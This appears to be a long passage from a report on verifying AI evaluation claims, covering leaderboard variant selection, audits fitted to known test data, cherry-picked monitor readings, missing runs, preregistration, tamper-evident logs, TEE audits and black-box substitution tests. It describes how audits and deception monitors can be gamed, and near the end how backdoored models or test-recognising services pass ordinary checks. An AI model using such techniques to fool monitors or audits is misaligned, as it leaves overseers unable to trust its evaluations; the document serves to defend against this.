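Singh and colleagues made the most detailed study of selection on a real leaderboard. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count private variants, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

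The size of the advantage is disputed. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a provider that tests 20 variants and keeps the best gains about 50 rating points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, a figure apparently left over from an earlier version. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the 100-point figure because the researchers had chosen the spread between simulated variants arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

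The two sides seem to be measuring different things. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high, or slightly less if some votes are ties. The operator's 11 points is therefore about what luck alone would produce. Singh and colleagues' simulated variants also differ in real skill, and new votes would not remove that part of the gain. They also report that two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlap slightly, so some of the difference may be luck.

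LMArena argues that one purpose of a good benchmark is to help providers find their best model. That is reasonable when the provider releases the winner, which did not happen with Llama 4, and when the Arena's voters want the same things as other users. LMArena also denies favouring large companies, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle.

New votes gradually correct for luck because they are independent of the choice of winner. If a rating averages 3,000 votes from before the choice with 3,000 from after it, about half of the inflation remains. The operator promised in its reply that if more than ten models had been in testing at once, it would mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The April 2026 policy goes further. Under it, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is marked as preliminary until the model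 has enough new votes. For models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before release, the provider must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes an earlier round of changes.

However, providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they dislike. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time, but the policy includes neither. It reduces the effect of luck on the published score, but the claim that no selection took place is as hard to check as before.

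### Fitting a model to a known test

Picking the highest-scoring of several similar models usually raises the reported score by a few points. A provider that knows the test data in advance can raise it far more with a single run, leaving no other results to withhold. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could earn a valid certificate for over 99 per cent accuracy on the auditor's data yet get less than 30 per cent right on new data from the same source.

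The cryptography works as intended. Let $f(W, S) = 1$ mean that the model with weights $W$ passes the audit on a data set $S$. The proof establishes

$$f(W, S_{\text{audit}}) = 1.$$

The auditor wants to know something broader, that the model would probably pass on other data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that it will meet in use:

$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[f(W, S) = 1] \text{ is high}.$$

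A pass is good evidence for the broader claim if the provider fixed $W$ without knowing the audit data. A provider who knew the data could have chosen $W$ to fit it, much as a student could memorise an answer sheet, so a pass would be poor evidence. A commitment to the weights does not solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the certified model is the one in use. A customer could verify that every answer came from that model and still find most of the answers wrong.

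The researchers obtained similar results for fairness. The difference between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable decision was close to zero on the audit data and close to its maximum elsewhere. Knowing only part of the audit data was sometimes enough to produce this result, and common statistical tests detected no problem with the training data.

Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, on six tables of data about people, such as census and credit records. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Customers would also quickly notice a chatbot that failed at almost everything outside one benchmark. For commercial language models, the more realistic concern is a model that is decent in general but suspiciously good on the published test.

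Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Of these, three had no protection, and three left out important details but suggested using public data sets, which would make them vulnerable. The remaining three schemes resist this kind of manipulation, but their proofs apply only to the data that the auditor or customers supplied.

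Because of this problem, a provider could fully satisfy the no-selection claim, $B = A(P)$, with a meaningless score by running the one test that the rule $P$ requires and publishing the result. So the rule also has to specify when the provider learns the test data, which should be after it commits to the model.

### Readings from inside a model

Some safety monitors examine a model's internal values instead of its answers. A monitor might, for example, use these values to estimate whether the model is trying to deceive the user, and raise an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold. A language model has dozens of layers, and each produces new values for every token. With 40 layers, five token positions and ten possible thresholds, a single run yields 2,000 different readings. Many would be nearly identical, so they are far from 2,000 independent attempts, but a provider can still look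 at all of them and report the most reassuring one. A complete list of runs would not reveal this, because all the readings come from the same run.

A certificate can record which part of a model the provider chose to report, but not how many others it tried first. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) describes a system that copies part of a model (a block) into a form that is easier to inspect and certifies how closely the copy matches the original. The certificate lists the block, the prompts and the thresholds, and anyone with the files can recompute the figures. Andric stresses that the results hold only for the prompts tested. One experiment on the small model GPT-2 used just two prompts, and the copy matched on practically every token. The choice of layer can matter too. When Andric replaced blocks of another small model with their copies, the average error across layers was about 0.38, but the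 error in the worst layer was about 2.03.

A provider can also choose the standard of success after seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. In its example, a bank's model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank has said that it prefers the explanation that changes the fewest facts about the applicant, so it should tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. The bank could instead announce that it prefers the smallest overall change, measured on a standard scale. That rule is also reasonable, but under it the bank would tell her that she would have got the loan with a permanent job, an income of €26,000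 and one more year of age, which hides the model's use of gender.

Hinns and colleagues found that auditors would struggle to detect this kind of cherry-picking even with full access to the procedure. There are usually many valid explanations, and the ordinary variation among them was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. An auditor who reproduces the reported explanation confirms only that the procedure can generate it. Cherry-picking is likely to be hard to detect in monitors too, since a provider can usually find a plausible technical reason for preferring one layer to another.

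### Missing runs and proofs

When a run is missing from the record, the provider may have hidden a bad result, but there are also innocent explanations. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, describes two published runs that scored near zero on one part of the test. One of the models had done worse than random guessing on that part but well on the other. The team concluded that the testing system had failed, publicly retracted both runs, and tested the models again. They revoked the certificates for the failed runs but kept them on record, so outsiders can still see what happened.

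If the developers had deleted the runs, the record would have looked the same as if they had hidden two bad results. A team can also inflate its results without meaning to. People tend to investigate scores that look too low and accept those that look too high, and a team that repeats only the suspiciously bad runs will end up with results that are too high.

Refusals cause a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 560 of the other 800 correctly. Its score is 56 per cent if refusals count as wrong answers and 70 per cent if the provider leaves them out. A provider would prefer 70 on a leaderboard, but 56 in a report on dangerous capabilities. Both figures are correct, and a proof of either would be valid.

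If the verifier knows how many runs are missing, she can calculate how much they could change the reported average. Suppose a provider publishes 95 of 100 planned runs, and the model refused harmful requests 98 per cent of the time on average in those 95. If it refused nothing in the five missing runs, the average over all 100 is 93.1 per cent. If it refused everything, the average is 98.1 per cent. She cannot calculate this range without knowing how many runs were planned.

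The number of missing runs is informative if she also knows how often runs fail for innocent reasons. If 2 per cent of runs crash, the chance of losing ten or more out of 100 is less than one in 10,000, so ten missing runs would be very suspicious. Two missing runs would be normal, even if they were the two with the worst results.

Missing proofs are easier to judge if honest failures are rare and unrelated to the content. Song requires that proof failures not depend on anything secret, and allows for a public log of outages and published rules on refusals and deadlines. A verifier could compare missing proofs with these records, and would have good reason to be suspicious if proofs went missing for one particular test while the log showed no outage. This comparison is only useful if the provider cannot add an outage to the log afterwards.

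Song allows for abandoned and retried proofs, but this only limits the chance that a provider proves something false. A provider that abandons whole evaluations doesn't need to prove anything false, because each run it keeps is genuine. For example, if one of 100 red-team runs gets the model to give dangerous instructions and the provider reports that run as a crash, the published failure rate falls from 1 per cent to zero.

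## How to make the record of evaluations complete

A provider can pass off a bad red-team run as a crash because it writes the record after seeing the result. In most other kinds of selection, the provider also learns something before it chooses. To make the record complete, the provider has to make its choices in public before it knows which ones will help it.

### What has to happen in which order

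One workable order is the following:

1. The provider publishes the rule $P$, or a regulator publishes it for the provider. The rule states which tests to run on which versions, when to stop, how to score refusals and which readings to report. The provider can then no longer pick the best month, the most reassuring layer of a monitor or a convenient standard of success.
2. The provider commits to the model, including its prompts and tools. After this it cannot fit the model to the questions or switch to a different checkpoint.
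3. An auditor or a public random source draws the test items, so the provider cannot choose easy ones.
4. The auditor gives each run the next number in a single series, which makes a missing run visible.
5. The auditor logs the start of each run before anyone knows the result. The provider cannot decide later that a bad run was only practice.
6. The provider publishes every result, or an explanation for each run that has none. The rule from step 1 says which explanations count, and it can treat any other gap as a failure.

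The third step makes private testing mostly harmless. The top scorer among the twenty equally good models in the earlier example reached 72.7 per cent by luck, and an official test on new questions would remove that advantage. If the variants differ in skill, private tests help the provider find the best one, and the official score will reflect its skill. The rule therefore has to cover only the official runs, not every test in development, which nobody could check anyway.

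A provider that can commit to twenty models, take twenty official tests and publish one result can still cherry-pick, so the runs need to be numbered. The numbering should be by provider or by test, because numbering by model would start each new variant again at run 1.

Some AI researchers already follow parts of this protocol to restrain themselves. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a 2026 study, locked its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts in a file with a published digest. Any change creates a new version with its own digest, and the researchers have to flag the deviation when they report results under that version. They argue that the danger of changing criteria is acute with language models because most criteria are in ordinary language and so are easy to reword.

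*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, specified in writing the direction and rough size of each expected result, along with the text to be published if the prediction failed. It then scored the final test data exactly once. Nine of thirteen outcomes matched the predictions, and without the written record readers could not have counted the four that didn't.

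*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) sets the protocol before the model to be tested is released, which reverses the usual order. ("P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.) The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their protocol on 25 March 2026 with a definition of which future models would count. Grok 4.20 was the first eligible model to appear, and five more followed. An outside researcher can't try configurations on an unreleased model, but its developer can, so providers still need the other steps.

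A rule published in advance may still be a bad one. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a programming language for study plans that can catch some mistakes before any data exist. If a plan allows testers to stop whenever they like, the program reports that the usual guarantee against false positives has no justification. If the plan specifies five looks at the data, each with a 1 per cent threshold, the overall chance of a false positive is at most 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent threshold at each look, the chance was about 14 per cent. The program checks only the plan, so someone else has to check that the provider followed it.

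### Drawing test items after the commitment

Luck and colleagues, who built models that passed an audit and failed on new data, also define what a sound audit should guarantee. Three of the four parts of their definition adapt the standard requirements for commitments and zero-knowledge proofs: an honest provider with an adequate model almost always passes, the provider cannot change the model after committing to it, and the audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the required property. The fourth part, which is new, requires that the provider fail with high probability if the model clearly lacks the property on the data it will receive in use. The word "clearly" is needed because a finite sample cannot separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it.

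To meet this definition, they propose a template called *commit-sample-prove*. The provider commits to the model, the auditor draws fresh items, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those items. The test data must be independent of the model and its training data, and drawing the items after the commitment ensures this.

For accuracy, let $\ell(W)$ be the model's true error rate and $\hat\ell(W)$ its error rate on $n$ test items. The auditor wants $\ell(W) \le t$, and passes the model if

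$$\hat\ell(W) \le t + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a margin for luck. A model with a true error rate of at most $t$ will then pass, and one with a true error rate above $t + 2\delta$ will fail, except with probability at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 items and a margin of 2 percentage points, the probability that the sample's error rate differs from the true rate by more than the margin is at most $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.0007. If the target error rate is 10 per cent, the auditor accepts up to 12 per cent on the sample, and a pass supports the claim that the true rate is no higher than 14 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

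The bound applies to a single audit, so repeated attempts raise the risk of a false pass. To keep the overall risk below 0.001, an auditor needs about 9,500 items if she allows one attempt, and about 13,250 items per attempt if she allows 20. She can make that correction only if she knows how many attempts there will be.

The items also have to come from a source the provider cannot study in full. Suppose a public beacon picks 1,000 questions from a downloadable set of 14,000. The provider doesn't know which questions will come up, but it could have trained the model on all 14,000 before committing. The template would still work as specified, but the "distribution" it certifies would be the public set. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on known public data or reuses test data after the provider has seen much of it.

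Creating fresh data for every audit takes a lot of time. If an expert needs five minutes to write and check a question, 10,000 questions take more than 800 hours. Proving the answers may well take less time. At the speed reported for FlashProve, proving 10,000 questions and answers of 200 tokens each would take about five hours on one GPU, though only for the integer version of the model.

Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting new data each time. The auditor could use secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their data, so her questions would stay secret and she could reuse them. Or she could audit continuously, using data from real users. The researchers leave a detailed comparison of the options to future work.

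Some properties do not fit the template. For example, a guarantee that training protected the privacy of people in the training data depends on data the provider chose, so the auditor has nothing to sample.

### Append-only logs

The protocol needs a record that the provider cannot quietly edit. A log built on a Merkle tree, the structure of hashes that some proof systems use to fix a computation, meets this need. Suppose the log has four entries:

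- $e_1$: run 1 started
- $e_2$: result of run 1
- $e_3$: run 2 started
- $e_4$: result of run 2

The log's operator hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, then hashes the results in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad r_4 = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

The last value, $r_4$, is the root. The operator signs it and publishes it. A change to any entry would change the root.

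An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For $e_3$, the operator sends $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes $e_3$ to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks that the result is $r_4$. A proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries and about 27 for a log of 80 million, because each doubling of the log adds one. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a log for the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design whose proofs were 3 kilobytes for 80 million events.

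A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without altering it. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had only three entries:

$$r_3 = H(h_{12}, h_3).$$

Now the operator sends her $h_{12}$, $h_3$ and $h_4$. She checks that the first two give $r_3$ and that all three give $r_4$. If the operator has meanwhile changed the result of run 1, $h_{12}$ is different, and the operator cannot find a set of values that gives both roots.

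These proofs compare the log only with roots the verifier already holds. An operator could therefore keep two versions. After $e_3$, it could show the regulator a log in which run 2 failed, and show customers one in which run 2 passed. Both versions extend the same first three entries, so both have valid proofs. The regulator and a customer can detect the deception only by comparing roots. They would then have two different signed roots for a log of four entries, which is evidence anyone can check. Observers who hold roots for logs of different lengths can ask for a consistency proof between them.

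If no outsider keeps copies of the roots, a provider can rebuild the log from scratch. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a system for logging decisions about AI requests, acknowledges this and presents its log as a local evidence mechanism rather than a "transparency ecosystem".

The usual precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that authenticate websites. An issuer that made a mistake or was hacked could once produce a certificate for a website without its owner ever finding out. Now owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. According to *Right to History*, the system protects billions of certificates.

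### What a log leaves out

A log can show that nobody has removed an entry, but not that every evaluation was entered. Bicakci recommends such a log for the grant evaluations described earlier. Anyone with a logged entry can check, among other things, that the agency scored the file the applicant submitted and that the timestamp predates any dispute. None of these checks would reveal an unlogged second evaluation of the same proposal.

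Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to deal with omissions. Several browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that logs have accepted it, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless. A leaderboard or a regulator could refuse to count any score that didn't come from a run whose start was logged. But the provider can still use an unlogged run to see how the model will do, and start an official run only if the result is good. If the questions are fixed and the answers vary little between runs, the official score will be much the same as the private one, and the log will contain only good runs.

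An auditor can prevent rehearsal by keeping the questions secret. She can encrypt the test items and give the key only to a TEE running an approved program. Before decrypting anything, the program must enter the run's number and the digests of the model and the test in the log, and obtain an inclusion proof. If the machine stops halfway for any reason, the log contains a start without a result. Because there is no other way to read the items, every run on them leaves a record, so a complete log is possible for this limited set of runs.

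Secrecy also reduces the need for fresh data, since the provider does not see the items even after the audit. But the items can't be reused indefinitely, because each published score reveals a little about them, and a provider that may take the test hundreds of times could gradually tune its model to it. Secrecy also depends on the auditor, who could leak the items to a favoured provider. If the provider answers the questions through its ordinary service, outside a TEE, it can read all of them the first time it takes the test.

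Nobody can show that a record of evaluations on a public benchmark is complete, because anyone can download the benchmark and run a model on it without leaving a trace. For example, a log of scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, may contain every official result and still omit other runs.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype of a test inside a TEE. A run proceeds as follows:

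1. The TEE starts and publishes an attestation of its software and a fresh public key.
2. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts the model to that key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the system.
4. The TEE releases a single overall result, together with an attestation that links it to the digests of the model and the test. Both go into a public log.

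Users can later talk to the model in another TEE, which looks up the audit in the log and loads the model only if its digest matches the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that binds together the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. This connects the audit result to the served model. As noted earlier, none of the surveyed providers documents such a link.

The design is meant to let a provider and an auditor work together without revealing their secrets to each other. The paper does not claim that the protocol records every run, but its order of steps comes close to doing so. The TEE publishes an attestation before it receives the model or the questions, and the auditor must encrypt the questions afresh for each new key, so she can count the runs. A complete record would also need run numbers and a rule that the TEE must show users every audit of a model. The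 published protocol fetches "the relevant attestation documents" but does not specify what happens if there are several.

The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (replies to toxic messages). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and the model at 16-bit precision on a GPU.

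| Measure | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the TEE costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the second figure seems to compare the ordinary processor with the GPU. By the prices in the table, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

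Even so, an audit with 10,000 questions of 200 tokens each would cost only about $116, which is little for something done a few times a year. But it would take nearly 13 days, and the method would be unworkable for a much larger model. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with a GPU that supports confidential computing. That may be pessimistic, since Cai and colleagues measured a performance loss of under 3 per cent on a busy H100.

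The certified score may also be a poor guide to the served model when a provider's full model does not fit in the TEE. In that case, the design has a TEE first compress the model and attest that the small version came from the large one. The provider can then audit the small version and serve the large one. In the tests, the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, though some of the gap comes from other settings. Their rates of toxic replies were almost the same, at 12 and 13 out of 500.

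Participants also have to trust the maker of the TEE, which here is Amazon. They could repeat an audit on several makers' hardware and rely on whichever attestation they trust, but then a flaw in any of the TEEs could expose the weights and the questions. The prototype's three benchmarks are all public, so a provider could have prepared its model for them. To prevent that, an auditor would have to supply secret questions, which the design allows.

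### What happened when medicine required registration

Medicine has longer experience with registration than AI evaluation does. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register, opened in 2000. Researchers who register a trial there state its purpose and design in advance and name the primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

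| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, not registered in advance | Published from 2000 on, registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials with a benefit fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent. Hidden trials are an unlikely explanation, because researchers rarely leave trials of this size unpublished. Registration stopped researchers from choosing the primary outcome after they had measured many.

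Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and the comparison cannot prove that it did. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had registered in advance, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as tougher comparisons in the later trials, since about 60 per cent of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute's own staff took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials.

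However, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier 57 per cent.

Later studies show that many researchers do not keep to what they registered. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 published trials against the register. Only four were never registered, but 92 were registered only after they ended. In 389 trials, researchers had described a clear primary outcome in advance. They changed it in 130 of these, most often by leaving it out or no longer calling it primary.

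*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29 to 37 per cent of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50 to 75 per cent in a secondary one. Many of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed the changes, so some of these discrepancies may be harmless. The numbers also varied widely between articles.

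Researchers are also supposed to report results to the register, but many don't. A 2007 US law requires this for certain trials. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found more registration and reporting for high-risk heart devices after the law, but didn't show that the law was the cause. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registered and published results in 74 per cent of the major trials it examined from leading journals.

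On 30 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. The letters asked for voluntary compliance, nearly two decades after the law requiring results was passed. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026) reported that the FDA's review had found no posted results for 29.6 per cent of studies past their deadline. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined.

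Registration made these failures countable, but counting them has done little to stop them. One group of researchers sent journals 58 letters, one for each trial in a six-week period whose published outcomes did not match the registered ones. A later experiment, which *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* also describes, gave journals' peer reviewers information about each study's registration and found no effect. Comparing a paper with its registration takes a person time and judgement, but software could compare a numbered log of AI evaluations with the published results if the rule is precise enough for it to apply.

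## What testing a live service from outside can detect

Most AI services come with neither certificates nor a public log of evaluations. A customer can still test a service without the provider's help by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. A basic test can cost less than a dollar. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and a provider can change the answers without changing the model, so a difference between the two sets of answers doesn't by itself prove that the models differ.

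### Comparing two samples of answers

Suppose a company sells access to a model with public weights. An auditor runs those weights on her own machine, sends the same prompts to her copy and to the service, and collects a sample of answers from each. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from her copy and $Q$ the distribution from the service. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a test of the hypothesis $P = Q$. The auditor fixes the probability of accusing an honest provider in advance, commonly at 5 or 1 per cent, and then wants a test with high power, which is the probability of detecting a substitute.

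If the weights are secret, an outside tester can compare the service's current answers with its answers from an earlier date. A difference would show that something has changed, but a match would not show that the service ever ran the advertised model.

The test uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel $k$, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. If $z$ and $z'$ are two independent answers from the auditor's copy, and $w$ and $w'$ two from the service, then

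$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(z,z')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2E[k(z,w)].$$

The formula compares how similar answers are within each source with how similar they are across the two sources. If the sources have the same distribution, the result is zero.

The simplest kernel scores 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this kernel to AI agents by observing which of several interchangeable tools an agent picks. Suppose the reference model picks tools A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the service picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two picks by the reference model match with probability $0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$. Two picks by the service match with probability 0.38, and one pick from each matches with probability 0.43. So

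$$\text{MMD}^2 = 0.54 + 0.38 - 2 \times 0.43 = 0.06,$$

which is also the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities ($0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2$).

In practice the auditor has only samples, and an estimate from samples is rarely zero even when the provider is honest. To see how large an estimate chance alone could produce, she can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the estimate. If she does this 999 times and only four of the shuffled estimates are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$, and she rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

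Exact matching is useless for long answers, because two 50-token answers to the same prompt will almost never be identical. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two answers have the same token. This kernel needs far fewer samples, but it compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one model writes "very good" half the time and "quite bad" the other half, and another model does the same with "very bad" and "quite good", the token frequencies at each position are the same and the distance is zero.

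### Eleven of 31 endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on known changes to five open models. The models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, and the test used an average of ten continuations per passage. With the false-positive rate set at 5 per cent, the median power was 77.4 per cent against models with reduced precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The test was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test passages were not. Replacing one model with another was the easiest change to detect. In a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, the power was 100 per cent for every pair of different models outside the Llama family and about 75 per cent for close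 relatives within it.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, run by nine companies. An endpoint passed if its answers matched either the full-precision weights or the 16-bit version. Eleven failed. At the 1 per cent level used, chance would be expected to produce fewer than one failure among 31 honest endpoints, so most of the differences are almost certainly real. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

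A test can detect a real difference even when the provider has not substituted another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and it failed every test. But its answers to the same prompt were unusually similar to one another. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and lowering it could have this effect even with the right weights. The researchers had requested the standard temperature, so a customer would still have reason to complain.

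The distance is also a poor measure of differences in quality. On a programming benchmark, it explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in score differences between endpoints. Some pairs had a large distance between them because they got the same problems wrong in different ways.

Later methods use other kinds of evidence. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, compare several of them:

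- RUT, a rank-based test, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. If both run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others.
- KBF relies on questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, which the model repeatedly gets wrong in the same way.
- IRIS asks for random outputs, which differ between models in characteristic ways.
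- LLMmap sends a few specially written prompts and uses a trained classifier to identify the model.

All of these, like *AgentProv*, compare the service with the claimed model in one reference configuration.

### Diluted substitutes

Cai and colleagues tested how well text comparisons, benchmark scores and log-probabilities (the model's own scores for the tokens it could have chosen) detect model substitution. Their test cases included models with reduced precision, services that sent only some requests to a substitute, and services that treated benchmark questions differently from other traffic. They concluded that text alone is a weak way to detect subtle or adaptive substitution. Log-probabilities were more informative, but many services do not release them.

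Benchmark scores can fail to reveal a cheap substitute that is nearly as good as the original. Suppose the attested model answers 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly and a compressed version answers 69 per cent. If each model is tested on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2 percentage points, too large to reliably detect a one-point drop. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level, an auditor would need about 33,000 questions for each model, or fewer if both models answer the same ones.

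Mixing weakens text comparisons quickly. If the service sends a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests to a substitute with distribution $S$, then $Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon S$, and

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \varepsilon^2\, \text{MMD}^2(P,S).$$

The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as many answers as for a complete replacement. If 250 answers are enough to detect a complete replacement, she needs about 25,000 to detect a 10 per cent mixture and 2.5 million for a 1 per cent mixture. The corresponding numbers for random checks by cryptographic proof were 29 and 299. Proofs require fewer checks because a single failure identifies a bad response, whereas a few bad responses only shift an average in a text comparison.

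A model's raw scores contain much more information than its text. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* measures how far the scores for three-token sequences move under various changes by summing the absolute differences across the whole vocabulary.

| Change | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, ordinary rounding differences on a GPU (largest) | 4 | 11 |
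| One step of fine-tuning on one example (smallest) | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit precision (smallest) | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model of the same family (smallest) | 329,096 | 643,719 |

The smallest dishonest change was more than 40 times the largest honest one, so a threshold of 15 to 20 separates them easily. The honest figures come from varying how many requests a GPU handled together, and a wider range of hardware might add more noise.

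In the proposed protocol, the user hides a few check tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and compares their scores with a table that a trusted party computed beforehand. The provider cannot read the prompt, so it can't tell which tokens are the check. This works only if the weights are public and the provider runs the model on encrypted inputs and returns its full scores. Running the model this way is slow, and ordinary commercial services do not do it.

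### Substitutes that appear only between tests

Hidden checks matter because a provider may behave well only when it recognises a test. *Trust from afar*, a 2026 study, examines this problem using GPT-2, a small, old model that is easy to modify. It investigates how many prompts an auditor needs to detect fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions, and a system that switches between models.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the type of modification. The switching responder passed tests of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of prompt exposed it. A backdoored model, which behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger, passed every ordinary test, but one prompt designed around the trigger detected it. In practice, an auditor will rarely know the trigger, which makes this result less encouraging.

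The study concludes that no statistical test can by itself rule out a provider switching models at audit time. This agrees with the earlier argument that an honest provider and a selective one can produce identical evidence. The study therefore proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof that ties each response to a committed model.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

False accusations are an equally serious problem. Lu and colleagues study coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run a developer's code. Providers of these agents may legitimately change the sampling settings, system prompt or amount of reasoning while still serving the advertised model.

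The researchers ran an honest service with the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine reasonable configurations, then audited it with six existing methods. Every method led to false accusations in at least one configuration. When the service had reasoning switched off, RUT, IRIS and the test by Gao and colleagues rejected the honest provider every time. KBF was generally more robust but rejected one of the reasoning configurations in 67.5 per cent of audits.

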